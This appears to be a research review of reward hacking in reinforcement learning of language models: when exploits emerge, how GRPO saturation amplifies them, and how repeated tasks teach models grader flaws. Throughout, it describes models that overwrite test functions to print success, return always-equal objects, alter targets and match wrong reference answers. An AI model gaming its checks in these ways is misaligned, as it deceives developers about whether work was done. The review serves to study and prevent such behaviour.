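One published trace also shows the policy using the always-equal object at step 40, describing it in its reasoning as a way of "ensuring equality with the target". By step 140, it was writing that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. Across a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share of the model's reasoning that defended them as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. So the model could use this exploit well before exploit reasoning crossed its threshold, and only later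 learned to describe it as an exploit.

### Forecasts from quiet checkpoints

To forecast sustained hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into a joint score, the share of hacked solutions for which the model's answers earned at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was 0.15, about 40 steps away when it reached 0.35 near step 124, and about 20 steps away when it was 0.55.

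A rising hack rate is itself a warning, so the team checked whether the score added anything to it. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Joint score | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a hack rate under 5% but a high joint score reached 37%, compared with 25% for checkpoints that were already hacking in 15–30% of rollouts but had a low score.

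The table holds the current hack rate constant, but not the training step. The hack rate and the score both rise during the run, so among checkpoints with a low hack rate, those with high scores probably come from much later than those with low scores. If developers knew when hacking usually emerges, the step number might predict it just as well as the score. The score could be more useful in a new run, where nobody knows this, but developers would need examples of hacked solutions to show the model, and they wouldn't have any for an exploit that nobody has thought of.

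Beigi and colleagues tested only coding tasks with pytest rewards and a known set of weaknesses, which they acknowledge may not represent the variety of real exploits. They also say their results don't prove that these abilities are the only mechanism behind hacking. Across checkpoints, the joint score correlated with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, but they don't present this as a full causal account.

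### Failed exploits, a retreat and a rebound

A hack rate can also fall before it rises. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Each run lasted 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

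From the first step, a large share of rollouts replaced the test function, but most of these replacements failed. At step 5, for example, Phi-4-mini wrote a solution to a string problem followed by three sensible-looking tests of its own. Its solution failed the third test, so the rollout earned only the 0.5 for compiling. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy rewrote the tests less often and tried to solve the problems. It rarely succeeded, because the problems were too hard for it.

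After about step 25, the policy went back to overwriting the test function, this time with code that only printed a success message. These rewrites earned the full reward of 3.5 and soon dominated training. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had write access, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without write access, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while the same models trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in both models across five random seeds.

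If a pilot had stopped at step 20, after about 5,000 rollouts, its developers would have seen the policy tamper with the tests, earn almost nothing for it, and turn to honest work. They could reasonably conclude that training discourages tampering and that write access is safe, but a few steps later that conclusion would be wrong. The pilot would also reassure them more than one with no tampering at all, because the reward would seem to have survived an attack.

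The rebound seems to depend mainly on how little reward the policy can earn honestly. Wu and Tang suggest instead that honest attempts during the retreat taught the policy what a passable output looks like, and so made its later hacks more effective. If so, capping the number of correct rollouts that contribute to each update should have delayed the rebound. In their experiments, lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made the retreat shorter and the rebound earlier in both models. With a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never rebounded, although Llama still did.

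The successful hack also takes less skill to write than the failed one, since printing a success message is easier than writing test cases. The early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat, because programmers often add a few tests after a solution, and the step 5 example looks like that. The print-only version could have been present at a low rate from the start and become more common once nothing else earned reward. If it appeared in one rollout in a thousand, it would have turned up about every four steps. Counting print-only rewrites in the first ten steps would help show whether the policy had to learn this exploit or only had to sample it by chance.

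### Does the skill have to come first?

Even if an ability always appears before an exploit, that doesn't prove it causes the exploit. Recognising a finished hack is easier than inventing one, so a model would probably pass a recognition test first even if the two abilities developed separately. Beigi and colleagues also revealed a lot in their questions, asking the model directly whether a solution could pass a limited evaluator while failing the task. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model identified when questioned were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

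Their forecasting table contains some evidence that fairly frequent hacking doesn't strictly require all three abilities, at least as the questions measure them. Some checkpoints were already hacking in 15–30% of rollouts while their joint score was low.

In addition to studying timing, the team ran ablation experiments. When they removed the activation directions for the three abilities from the trained model as it ran, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels, had a smaller effect. Removing the three ability directions barely changed the model's coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved, from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 0.44. Adding the three ability directions increased hacking.

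This is good evidence that the trained model draws on something along those directions when it hacks. But the researchers computed the directions at step 200, when hacking was already common, and a trained model can rely on an ability to hack without having needed it to start hacking. If the hack rate was near its ceiling of 65% before the ablation, it would still have been roughly 39% afterward. The ablation also reduced narrow-honest solutions and increased ordinary failures, so it disrupted more than hacking, and the team cautions against treating it as a clean remedy. A stronger test would suppress the directions from the first step of training and see whether hacking began later.

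The joint score and the hack rate also tended to rise with model size. With the same training budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a joint score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, a 7-billion-parameter model with 0.62 and 48%, and a 14-billion-parameter model with 0.78 and 65%. This is consistent with hacking needing the three abilities, but larger models are better at most things, so other abilities could explain the increase. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest joint score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time, so a model can be strong in all three abilities and still hack less than models with lower scores.

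Changing what a model has learned before the run is a more direct test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the file that checks the answer. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) happened to contain cheating. All of them still had a hack rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several were cheating within 100 steps, and two reached peak hack rates of 80–90%.

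In a follow-up, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. This establishes that earlier learning can change when an exploit emerges, but not that the models had lacked a skill, because the examples both demonstrated a trick and made it more probable. A model that can write code can easily make a checking function return "true", so the examples could have produced the whole result by raising the rate at which the models tried this at the start, even if that rate was still too low to detect.

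In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta instead supplied knowledge through synthetic documents that described the tricks and called them misaligned. They trained four open models on these documents before reinforcement learning. One was the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen coder, and the test suite had essentially the same three weaknesses. All four models learned to hack during runs of 500 steps. Models given only the documents or only reinforcement learning rarely passed even the exploitable tests.

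That is hard to reconcile with the run by Beigi and colleagues, in which the same Qwen model learned to hack with no such documents. The two teams' rewards may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used a hard subset of CodeContests and rewarded only a full pass, so their models had little to learn from unless they already knew a trick. Beigi's model received partial credit and solved up to half of its problems honestly, so it had many rewarded steps to learn from. Neither team tested this explanation, and their setups differed in other ways too.

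Lack of knowledge about a trick may not have been the obstacle in any case. Hu and colleagues quizzed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder before any reinforcement learning, and it could already identify all three mechanisms as reward hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes similar trouble getting models to hack unprompted. Across many variants of reinforcement learning, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. A model that can cheat when asked has the skill, and its exploit comes late only because it rarely tries to cheat unasked. Some models may have lacked the skill itself, since EleutherAI found the Llama family much worse than others at finding exploits even when told to look.

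A model can also reason more about its grader without starting to exploit it soon after. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how tasks might be scored or monitored, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. During this period, the rate of observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments. Perhaps the environments had few weaknesses, or the period studied ended before exploits emerged. A developer who took the increase in such reasoning as a sign of imminent hacking would have been wrong for that part of the run.

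## Why do exploits pay more once the solvable tasks are solved?

A model that can cheat but rarely does may start cheating more often without learning anything new about how to cheat. The exploit earns the same reward throughout a run, but GRPO updates the policy only on groups of rollouts where some pass and others fail. Once all of a task's rollouts pass, the task drops out of the update. The groups that still contribute come increasingly from tasks that are hard, have faulty tests or can be exploited, so the exploit accounts for a growing share of the training signal.

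### A pool of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks and the policy makes 8 rollouts of each. It can learn to solve 700 of them. Another 250 are beyond it, and it fails them every time. It can't solve the last 50 honestly either, but their tests have a flaw, which it exploits in 10% of rollouts. With a pass rate of p, a group of 8 is mixed with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, which gives these expected numbers as the policy improves on the 700 solvable tasks:

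| Success rate on solvable tasks | Mixed groups from solvable tasks | Mixed groups from exploitable tasks | Exploitable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 694 | 28 | 4% |
| 90% | 399 | 28 | 7% |
| 95% | 236 | 28 | 11% |
| 99% | 54 | 28 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 6 | 28 | 84% |

The exploit's rate stays at 10% throughout this table. In a real run, training would also raise that rate, but holding it fixed separates the effect of saturation from the exploit's own growth. Most of the shift comes late, so a pilot that stopped when the policy solved 90% of the solvable tasks would end with the exploitable share at 7%, not much above where it started.

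Mixed groups don't all contribute equally to the update, but accounting for this changes the result little. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from a group of G rollouts with k passes is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the rollouts pass. With this weighting, the exploitable share rises from about 3% at a 50% success rate to 37% at 99%. In recipes that don't divide by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the variance, and the share rises from 2.5% to 39% over the same range.

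The policy also learns different things from mixed groups on the two kinds of task. On a nearly solved task, a typical mixed group has seven passes and one failure. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38, so the policy mostly learns to avoid a rare mistake. On an exploitable task, a typical mixed group has seven failures and one pass, which is the exploit and gets an advantage of +2.65.

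Saturation also removes a possible check on the exploit's spread. If the exploit also works on a solved task, a group with seven honest passes and one dishonest one has no variation in reward, so training there neither favours nor discourages the exploit. If the habit carries over from the 50 tasks where it raises reward, the reward on the solved tasks would not discourage it.

### Does a larger share make the exploit grow faster?

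In the simplest version of GRPO, the effect of exploits on the policy doesn't necessarily grow as the solvable tasks are solved. If the algorithm averages over all 1,000 groups, the 28 exploitable ones contribute as much to the policy update at a 99% success rate on the solvable tasks as they did at 50%. Their share of the update is larger only because the contribution from honest solutions has shrunk.

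That can still matter, because all tasks train the same weights. Updates from honest solutions become weaker, including those that happened to work against the exploit. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale their updates, so the same gradient from the exploit can move the weights further once the gradients from honest solutions shrink.

Many recipes make the effect much more direct by discarding uniform groups, in which all rollouts pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system for training a 32-billion-parameter model on math. The share of tasks with every rollout correct kept rising during training, so each batch had fewer and fewer useful groups. The team added dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. This raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42 to 50.

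Suppose each step in the example uses 256 groups. Without dynamic sampling, about 7 of them are mixed groups from exploitable tasks at any stage of the run. With dynamic sampling, the number is about 10 when the policy solves half its solvable tasks and about 88 when it solves 99%. The policy has to attempt about 3,100 tasks to fill the later batch, compared with about 350 for the earlier one. The exploit is no more common per rollout at the later stage, but each update contains nearly nine times as many mixed groups from exploitable tasks. Dynamic sampling therefore makes a late exploit appear earlier when measured in steps, but much less so when measured in rollouts.

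Dropping the uniform groups without replacing them changes the mix in the same way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in runs of more than 7,000 steps, and averaged each update over the remaining groups. In the example, that would raise the exploitable groups' weight in the average late in the run from about 3% to 35%. They also permanently removed each task once its pass rate reached 90%. This rule would remove an exploitable task too, but only after the policy had learned to exploit it nearly every time.

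*ReNCE* (2026) filters more aggressively, training only on groups in which at least half the rollouts fail. In the example, a task with a 99% success rate would meet that condition about once in 1.5 million groups, so practically all of the signal would come from the exploit.

Khatri and colleagues found that both of their filters raised the level of performance their model was approaching, measured on held-out mathematics problems. If the verifier is reliable, the tasks left after filtering are hard, and it makes sense to concentrate on them. The danger depends on how many of those tasks have flaws that the policy can exploit.

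### When the honest task varies in difficulty

In the 1,000-task example, honest work and the exploit earn reward on different tasks. In Prime Intellect's planted-word experiments, both earn reward on the same task. In one set of runs, the visible task was to write a short text that followed a list of rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The company kept the hidden reward the same while changing how many rules applied and how they were scored.

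| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during the run | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule applies | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must follow any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

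The exploit took over fastest when the visible task was unreachable, somewhat later when it was already solved, and latest when the model could gradually improve at it. But the company reports only one figure for each setting, so chance may explain part of this order. The two settings that allowed gradual improvement differ by 19 steps, while only 7 steps separate the faster of them from the slower setting where the task was already solved.

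Prime Intellect attributes the result to a limit on the information each update carries, for which the visible and hidden rewards compete. Plain policy gradient has no such limit, because adding an honest gradient leaves the hidden one unchanged. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards does create one. Suppose the hidden word counts for 20% of the reward and appears in one rollout of eight. If all eight visible scores are equal, the word alone determines the advantages, and its rollout gets +2.65 however small the word's weight is. If the honest task still separates good rollouts from bad ones, and the visible scores vary independently of the word with a standard deviation of 0.25, the word contributes only about +0.83, roughly a third as much. If the company's runs skipped the division, the optimiser's rescaling could have had a similar effect.

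In another of its experiments, the company added a visible rule that no word could contain the letter v. The hidden word was "silver", so using it now broke a rule, yet the addition sped up the hacking. So many English words contain a v that the visible score levelled off early, and the hidden word became the main way left to gain reward. The penalty was probably weak as well. If the rule is scored as simply kept or broken, a response that has already broken it with "have" or "every" loses nothing more by adding "silver". A developer who adds a check to stop a known exploit would need to confirm that honest rollouts can pass it.

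### Saturation with nothing to exploit

Saturation by itself doesn't produce an exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model states the decision and cites the features that determined it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the team could compute exactly which features mattered and score every rollout with a gold reward.

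One of the verifiers checked only whether the decision was right. Nearly every rollout passed within a few steps, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The gold reward went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The verifier couldn't detect bad explanations, but they earned no more than good ones, so the model had no incentive to produce them.

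Another verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and ignored superfluous ones, so padding the list did earn more reward. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another, while the gold reward fell to 0.667 and 0.639. These runs also had 68 and 51 steps without any signal, probably because the padded answers were earning full reward. Saturation can therefore speed up an exploit's growth, but it can also stop that growth once the exploit is so common that all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

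Across 13 runs, the damage to the gold reward was roughly proportional to how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, multiplied by the share of training steps that carry any signal. When the team repeated the work with different software and models, the sizes changed but the general ordering held. The rule predicts little damage for a run with almost no signal, but it underestimated the outcome-only run's loss by about half. In the repeat, the outcome-only verifier gave no signal in 113 of 150 steps. With a different random seed, the run ended 0.094 below its control, as far as the run that had learned padding. Part of that gap may be improvement that the control made and the outcome-only run missed, but Arunkumar and colleagues warn that a run with so little signal can also drift in ways its verifier doesn't register.

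### How far real task pools shift

Uniform groups are common from the beginning of training. Bay and Yearick used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's published solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that, with groups of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) measured actual runs over their first 200 steps. About 34% of groups were mixed for the smallest model, and in most of the rest every attempt failed. For the larger models, 44% to 49% were mixed. More of the uniform groups were all-correct as model size increased, so a stronger model reaches saturation sooner on the same tasks.

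The tasks left after the easy ones drop out can include some with faulty tests as well as some that are truly hard. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs taken from GitHub. They had two language models write alternative fixes, then ran each task's tests on them. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

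The never-solved tasks with faulty tests did little harm because all the rollouts in a group nearly always failed, so these tasks supplied only 0.9% of the mixed groups in training. Sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests were 16.6% of the tasks and supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups. Dropping every never-solved task, a common filter, left that share at 19.9%. In one task with a faulty test, the policy had to add a warning to the pandas library, and a hidden test required the exact sentence the library's developers had used. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the official sentence passed. GRPO then reinforced reciting the sentence rather than simply fixing the issue.

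The shift from 16.6% to 19.5% is far smaller than the one in the 1,000-task example. Training lasted only 80 steps, and about 62% of groups were still mixed, averaged over the run. There may have been a late effect, however. Through step 40, models trained on the original tasks and models trained on the audited tasks scored about the same on held-out problems. By step 80, those trained on the original tasks had fallen to 48%, while those trained on the audited tasks were at 53%. Faulty tasks may have gained influence as the easier ones saturated, but the models had also been through the task set two and a half times by then, and repetition could explain the result too.

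Wrong answers did not become more common either. About a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, and stricter tests rejected about 19% of passing patches throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites a similar case in which the reward going to wrong answers did not grow over 800 steps on a set of basic Python problems with leaky tests. The review's explanation is that a verifier's mistakes behave much like random noise when the policy cannot aim for them. If so, saturation would amplify only the flaws that a policy can exploit deliberately or at least repeatedly.

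### Fresh tasks, and tasks that are too hard

A natural objection is that developers remove solved tasks from the pool. If they replace the 700 solved tasks in the example with 700 new ones that the model solves half the time, the exploitable share drops from 35% back to 4%.

The replacement tasks must be of the right difficulty, because the formula for mixed groups is symmetrical. A task with a 0.1% success rate gives as little signal as one with 99.9%, and with 700 such tasks the exploitable share would be 84% again. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) measured how often groups gave no signal on 1,024 difficult Sudoku puzzles presented as images. For a model that had not trained on easier puzzles, 99.7% of groups were uniform, and every attempt in those groups failed. After training on two easier levels, 54.7% were uniform. Sampling larger groups did not solve the problem for the model without that training.

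So the order of tasks matters, but working up from easy to hard doesn't guarantee safety. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that this order led to earlier hacking than many others, perhaps because honest successes are rare among the hard tasks at the end.

Developers can also get more honest signal from their existing tasks. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) takes problems the policy never solves and creates simpler ones that practice the missing skills. In a preliminary test with 98 such problems, help drawn from stronger models' solutions raised the policy's average accuracy from 0% to 46.9%. For problems the policy almost always solves, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts rollouts partway through one of its rare wrong answers. The policy then has to recover from the mistake, and it fails often enough that the group again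 contains both right and wrong answers. Either method should keep honest tasks competing with an exploit for longer, though both papers are about improving reasoning, not preventing hacking.

Models may also exploit verifiers more on harder tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that distinguishes eastbound trains from westbound ones. A weak verifier also accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains, which states no rule. Across all the models tested, such shortcuts appeared 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. When the team trained a model against the weak verifier, the gap between its scores on that verifier and on a stricter check opened partway through the run and kept widening.

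Listing the trains is about as easy at level 20 as at level 1, but other exploits get harder as the task does. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models from their arithmetic game on two sets of programming problems, and all of them cheated less on the harder set. The highest cheating rate on that set was 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The researchers attribute the drop to cheating being harder on those problems.

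New tasks can also bring new flaws. Suppose every refresh of the example pool replaces the 700 solved tasks and adds 50 exploitable ones. The old exploitable tasks stay because the policy still fails most of its attempts at them. After five refreshes, the pool has 300 exploitable tasks, and they supply about 20% of the mixed groups even though the honest tasks are as informative as at the start. The pass rate alone can't identify the exploitable tasks, because a task whose test the policy exploits in 10% of rollouts produces the same rewards as a hard problem that it solves 10% of the time.

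## What do repeated passes over the same tasks teach a model about its grader?

Long runs reuse tasks because developers eventually run out of new ones to replace those the model has solved. Verified tasks are scarce because each needs a reference answer or a test suite. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of roughly 100,000 tasks for training an open language model. At INTELLECT-3's 256 tasks per step, one pass over a pool that size takes about 390 steps. A 200-step pilot would cover about half the tasks and repeat none. In a 4,000-step run, the model would see each task about ten times and, with 16 rollouts per visit, make about 160 attempts at it.

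The number of passes over the same tasks depends as much on the size of the pool as on the length of the run. If the 200-step pilot had only 1,000 tasks, it would go through all of them 51 times, far more often than the full run would.

### Telling a memorised answer from an exploit

Repetition can teach a policy to recite the answer to a particular task without working it out. It can also teach the policy a flaw in that task's grader, such as a wrong reference answer or a weak test that passes one faulty program.

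Other flaws are common to all the graders. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a faulty math checker that could accept a wrong response if the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. It passed 83% of the incorrect responses in the researchers' tests. A policy that learned to mention many numbers could exploit this on any task with that checker, including tasks it had never seen, whereas knowing one task's answer or wrong reference helps only on that task.

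In *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, a policy learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code that overwhelmed the judge model. Adding one style check, the same for every task, stopped this behavior. Developers can't fix wrong reference answers with a single check, because they have to find and correct each one.

The training reward rises in all these cases. To tell them apart, developers need a held-out task pool, which the policy never trains on, and a held-out verifier, which measures the gold reward. The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of learning on its own.

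| What the policy learned | Training tasks, training verifier | Training tasks, held-out verifier | New tasks, training verifier | New tasks, held-out verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Answers to particular tasks | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Flaws of individual graders | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| A flaw shared by all graders | Rises | Flat | Rises | Flat |

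Training logs can't replace the held-out verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers cases that differ in which responses are actually correct but have the same verifier scores. Training would be identical in each case, down to the gradients, so no analysis of the logs can determine which responses are actually correct.

Every 25 training steps, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored responses to a separate set of evaluation tasks with both the training verifier and a panel of reference judges. The two scores diverged most when the training verifier was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini. Because the scores diverged on tasks not used for training, the policy had probably learned something about the training verifier that applied across tasks.

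A public benchmark can be a poor held-out pool because the model may have memorised its answers in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect rewards led Qwen models to recall memorised answers to benchmarks, including MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) instead set aside 1,000 random problems from its own training collection. These resemble the problems used for training, though the model may still have seen some of the held-out problems in pretraining.

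### One problem, repeated for more than 1,000 steps

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem, with 1,024 attempts per step. The problem asks for a wind speed, and its reference answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong; the exact value is about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of samples and 12.8 in 6%. Within 100 steps it was answering 12.8 almost every time, so training had replaced a more accurate answer with the one the grader accepted.

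Training on a single problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 74.0%, and its average over six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its responses to the training problem began to degrade. At step 1,860 they mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. The gibberish may have persisted because the verifier checked only the final answer and training included a bonus for varied output.

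The team also tried other reference answers. When the reference was 4, which the model sometimes gave before training, it learned to answer 4, and its best MATH-500 score was only 57.0%. When the reference was an arbitrary large number that the model never guessed, the score was 64.4%, about the same as with the bonus for variety and no reward. So the wrong answer that the model could learn did more harm than the one it couldn't, and the harm extended beyond the training problem. Learning to justify a wrong answer may have damaged the model's reasoning more generally, so the lower score doesn't mean that it began answering 4 elsewhere.

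*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the benefit of training on very few problems depends heavily on the model. They trained models on eight math problems, with eight copies of each per step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on them for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward by step 55, after about 440 passes, and gained only 10.8 points. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which suggests that it had memorised them.

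### How many passes can a run tolerate?

Tan, Geng and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each task came up (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025). Repeating tasks up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance on test problems, while 100 repeats caused clear overfitting. This roughly agrees with a run by Wang and colleagues on 1,209 problems, in which test performance improved little after step 1,000, or about 106 passes.

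Some runs stalled much sooner. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language that can check proofs of a program's correctness. In a run of about 13 passes, reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, then diverged from the training reward. The same verifier scored both sets of tasks, so an exploit that worked on every task should have raised both rewards. The divergence suggests instead that the model memorised answers or exploited flaws in particular tasks. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw no further improvement after three passes over correctly labelled math problems. When the reference answers were random numbers, their model collapsed by the end of the second pass.

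| Run | Passes | Performance on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random reference answers, Zhu and Kang | 2 | Collapsed |
| Correct reference answers, Zhu and Kang | 3 | Stopped improving |
| Dafny programs | 13 or fewer | Peaked, then diverged from training reward |
| Varied repetition, Tan and colleagues | 25 | No significant loss |
| Varied repetition, Tan and colleagues | 100 | Clear overfitting |
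| 1,209 problems, Wang and colleagues | about 106 | Stopped improving |
| One problem, Wang and colleagues | about 180,000 | Still strong, despite gibberish on the training problem |

Scores after a single pass can also mislead. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), coding test scores after one pass ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 depending on the training tasks and reward, mostly because some runs had not yet learned the expected response format. From the fifth pass on, the runs had similar coding and math scores, except for one that dipped and then recovered.

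### Do models reproduce wrong reference answers?

Models learn to match a grader's wrong answers, at least when the errors are ones they already tend to make. Earlier research had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were unusable as errors, mostly because they were correct. They removed these and trained a model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, but its average training reward was 149% higher, meaning it matched the wrong references about two and a half times as often as the other model matched the right ones. The wrong answers were easy for the policy to find because a Qwen model had generated them.

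Rahman and colleagues replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. For Llama on math, training reward rose at almost the same rate whether 0% or 90% of the references were wrong.

The effect of wrong labels can take time to appear. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave half of their training problems wrong labels. Accuracy against the true answers at first rose equally on mislabelled and correctly labelled problems, but later fell behind on the mislabelled ones. The researchers attribute the early gains on mislabelled problems to shared weights, since reasoning learned from correct labels also helps on other problems. A pilot run that ended before the two groups diverged would miss most of the damage.

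As in the single-problem experiment, the harm depended on whether the model could produce the wrong answer. With 90% of labels wrong, average math accuracy fell from 24.8% to 21.7% if the model could produce the wrong labels, and rose to 36.2% if it couldn't. However, the team chose the producible wrong labels from the model's rollouts during training, so the experiment only imperfectly tests the effect of a fixed error that the model meets on every pass.

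Models can also retain errors after the training pass in which they learned them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked false statements that models had made up and training had then reinforced. The models retained these statements through the end of a second pass while memorising new ones. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't fix this.

### Weak tests and repeated mistakes

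Experiments with random scoring errors show little about what a model learns from repeating tasks. If a verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random, a wrong program that passes once will fail nine times out of ten on later attempts, whereas a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redrew its errors whenever a task came up again, and its controlled experiments did not model errors that persist across attempts.

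In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied persistent errors in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with leaky tests. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other added about a hundred more per task.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two sets of runs ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Wrong programs earned about as much reward in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy was not repeating one memorised program. This is evidence against gradual memorisation, but only for small models on short tasks.

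*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether a flaw spreads more easily when many tasks share it. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After 400 steps, this share had fallen to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but was 16.0% when it accepted the same wrong answer for all of them.

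The second figure averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so the setting did not reliably increase cheating. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. At still higher learning rates, even the flaws unique to one problem began to spread, and accuracy on that setting collapsed.

The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When a grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. If only one grader has a flaw, training on the other 63 problems therefore discourages the wrong answer it accepts. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a flaw no longer mattered.

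This protection may be weaker in language models. The resistance from another task depends on how often the policy gives the same wrong answer there, and a policy would hardly ever answer a geometry question with a faulty sorting program. Other tasks could therefore provide little resistance to a long error specific to one task.

### The missing experiment

Little direct evidence shows that large models memorise individual graders' flaws over many passes. The wind-speed run covers one problem, and the larger experiments with wrong answers mostly used mistakes the models already tended to make. None of these experiments isolates the effect of repetition on a rare flaw.

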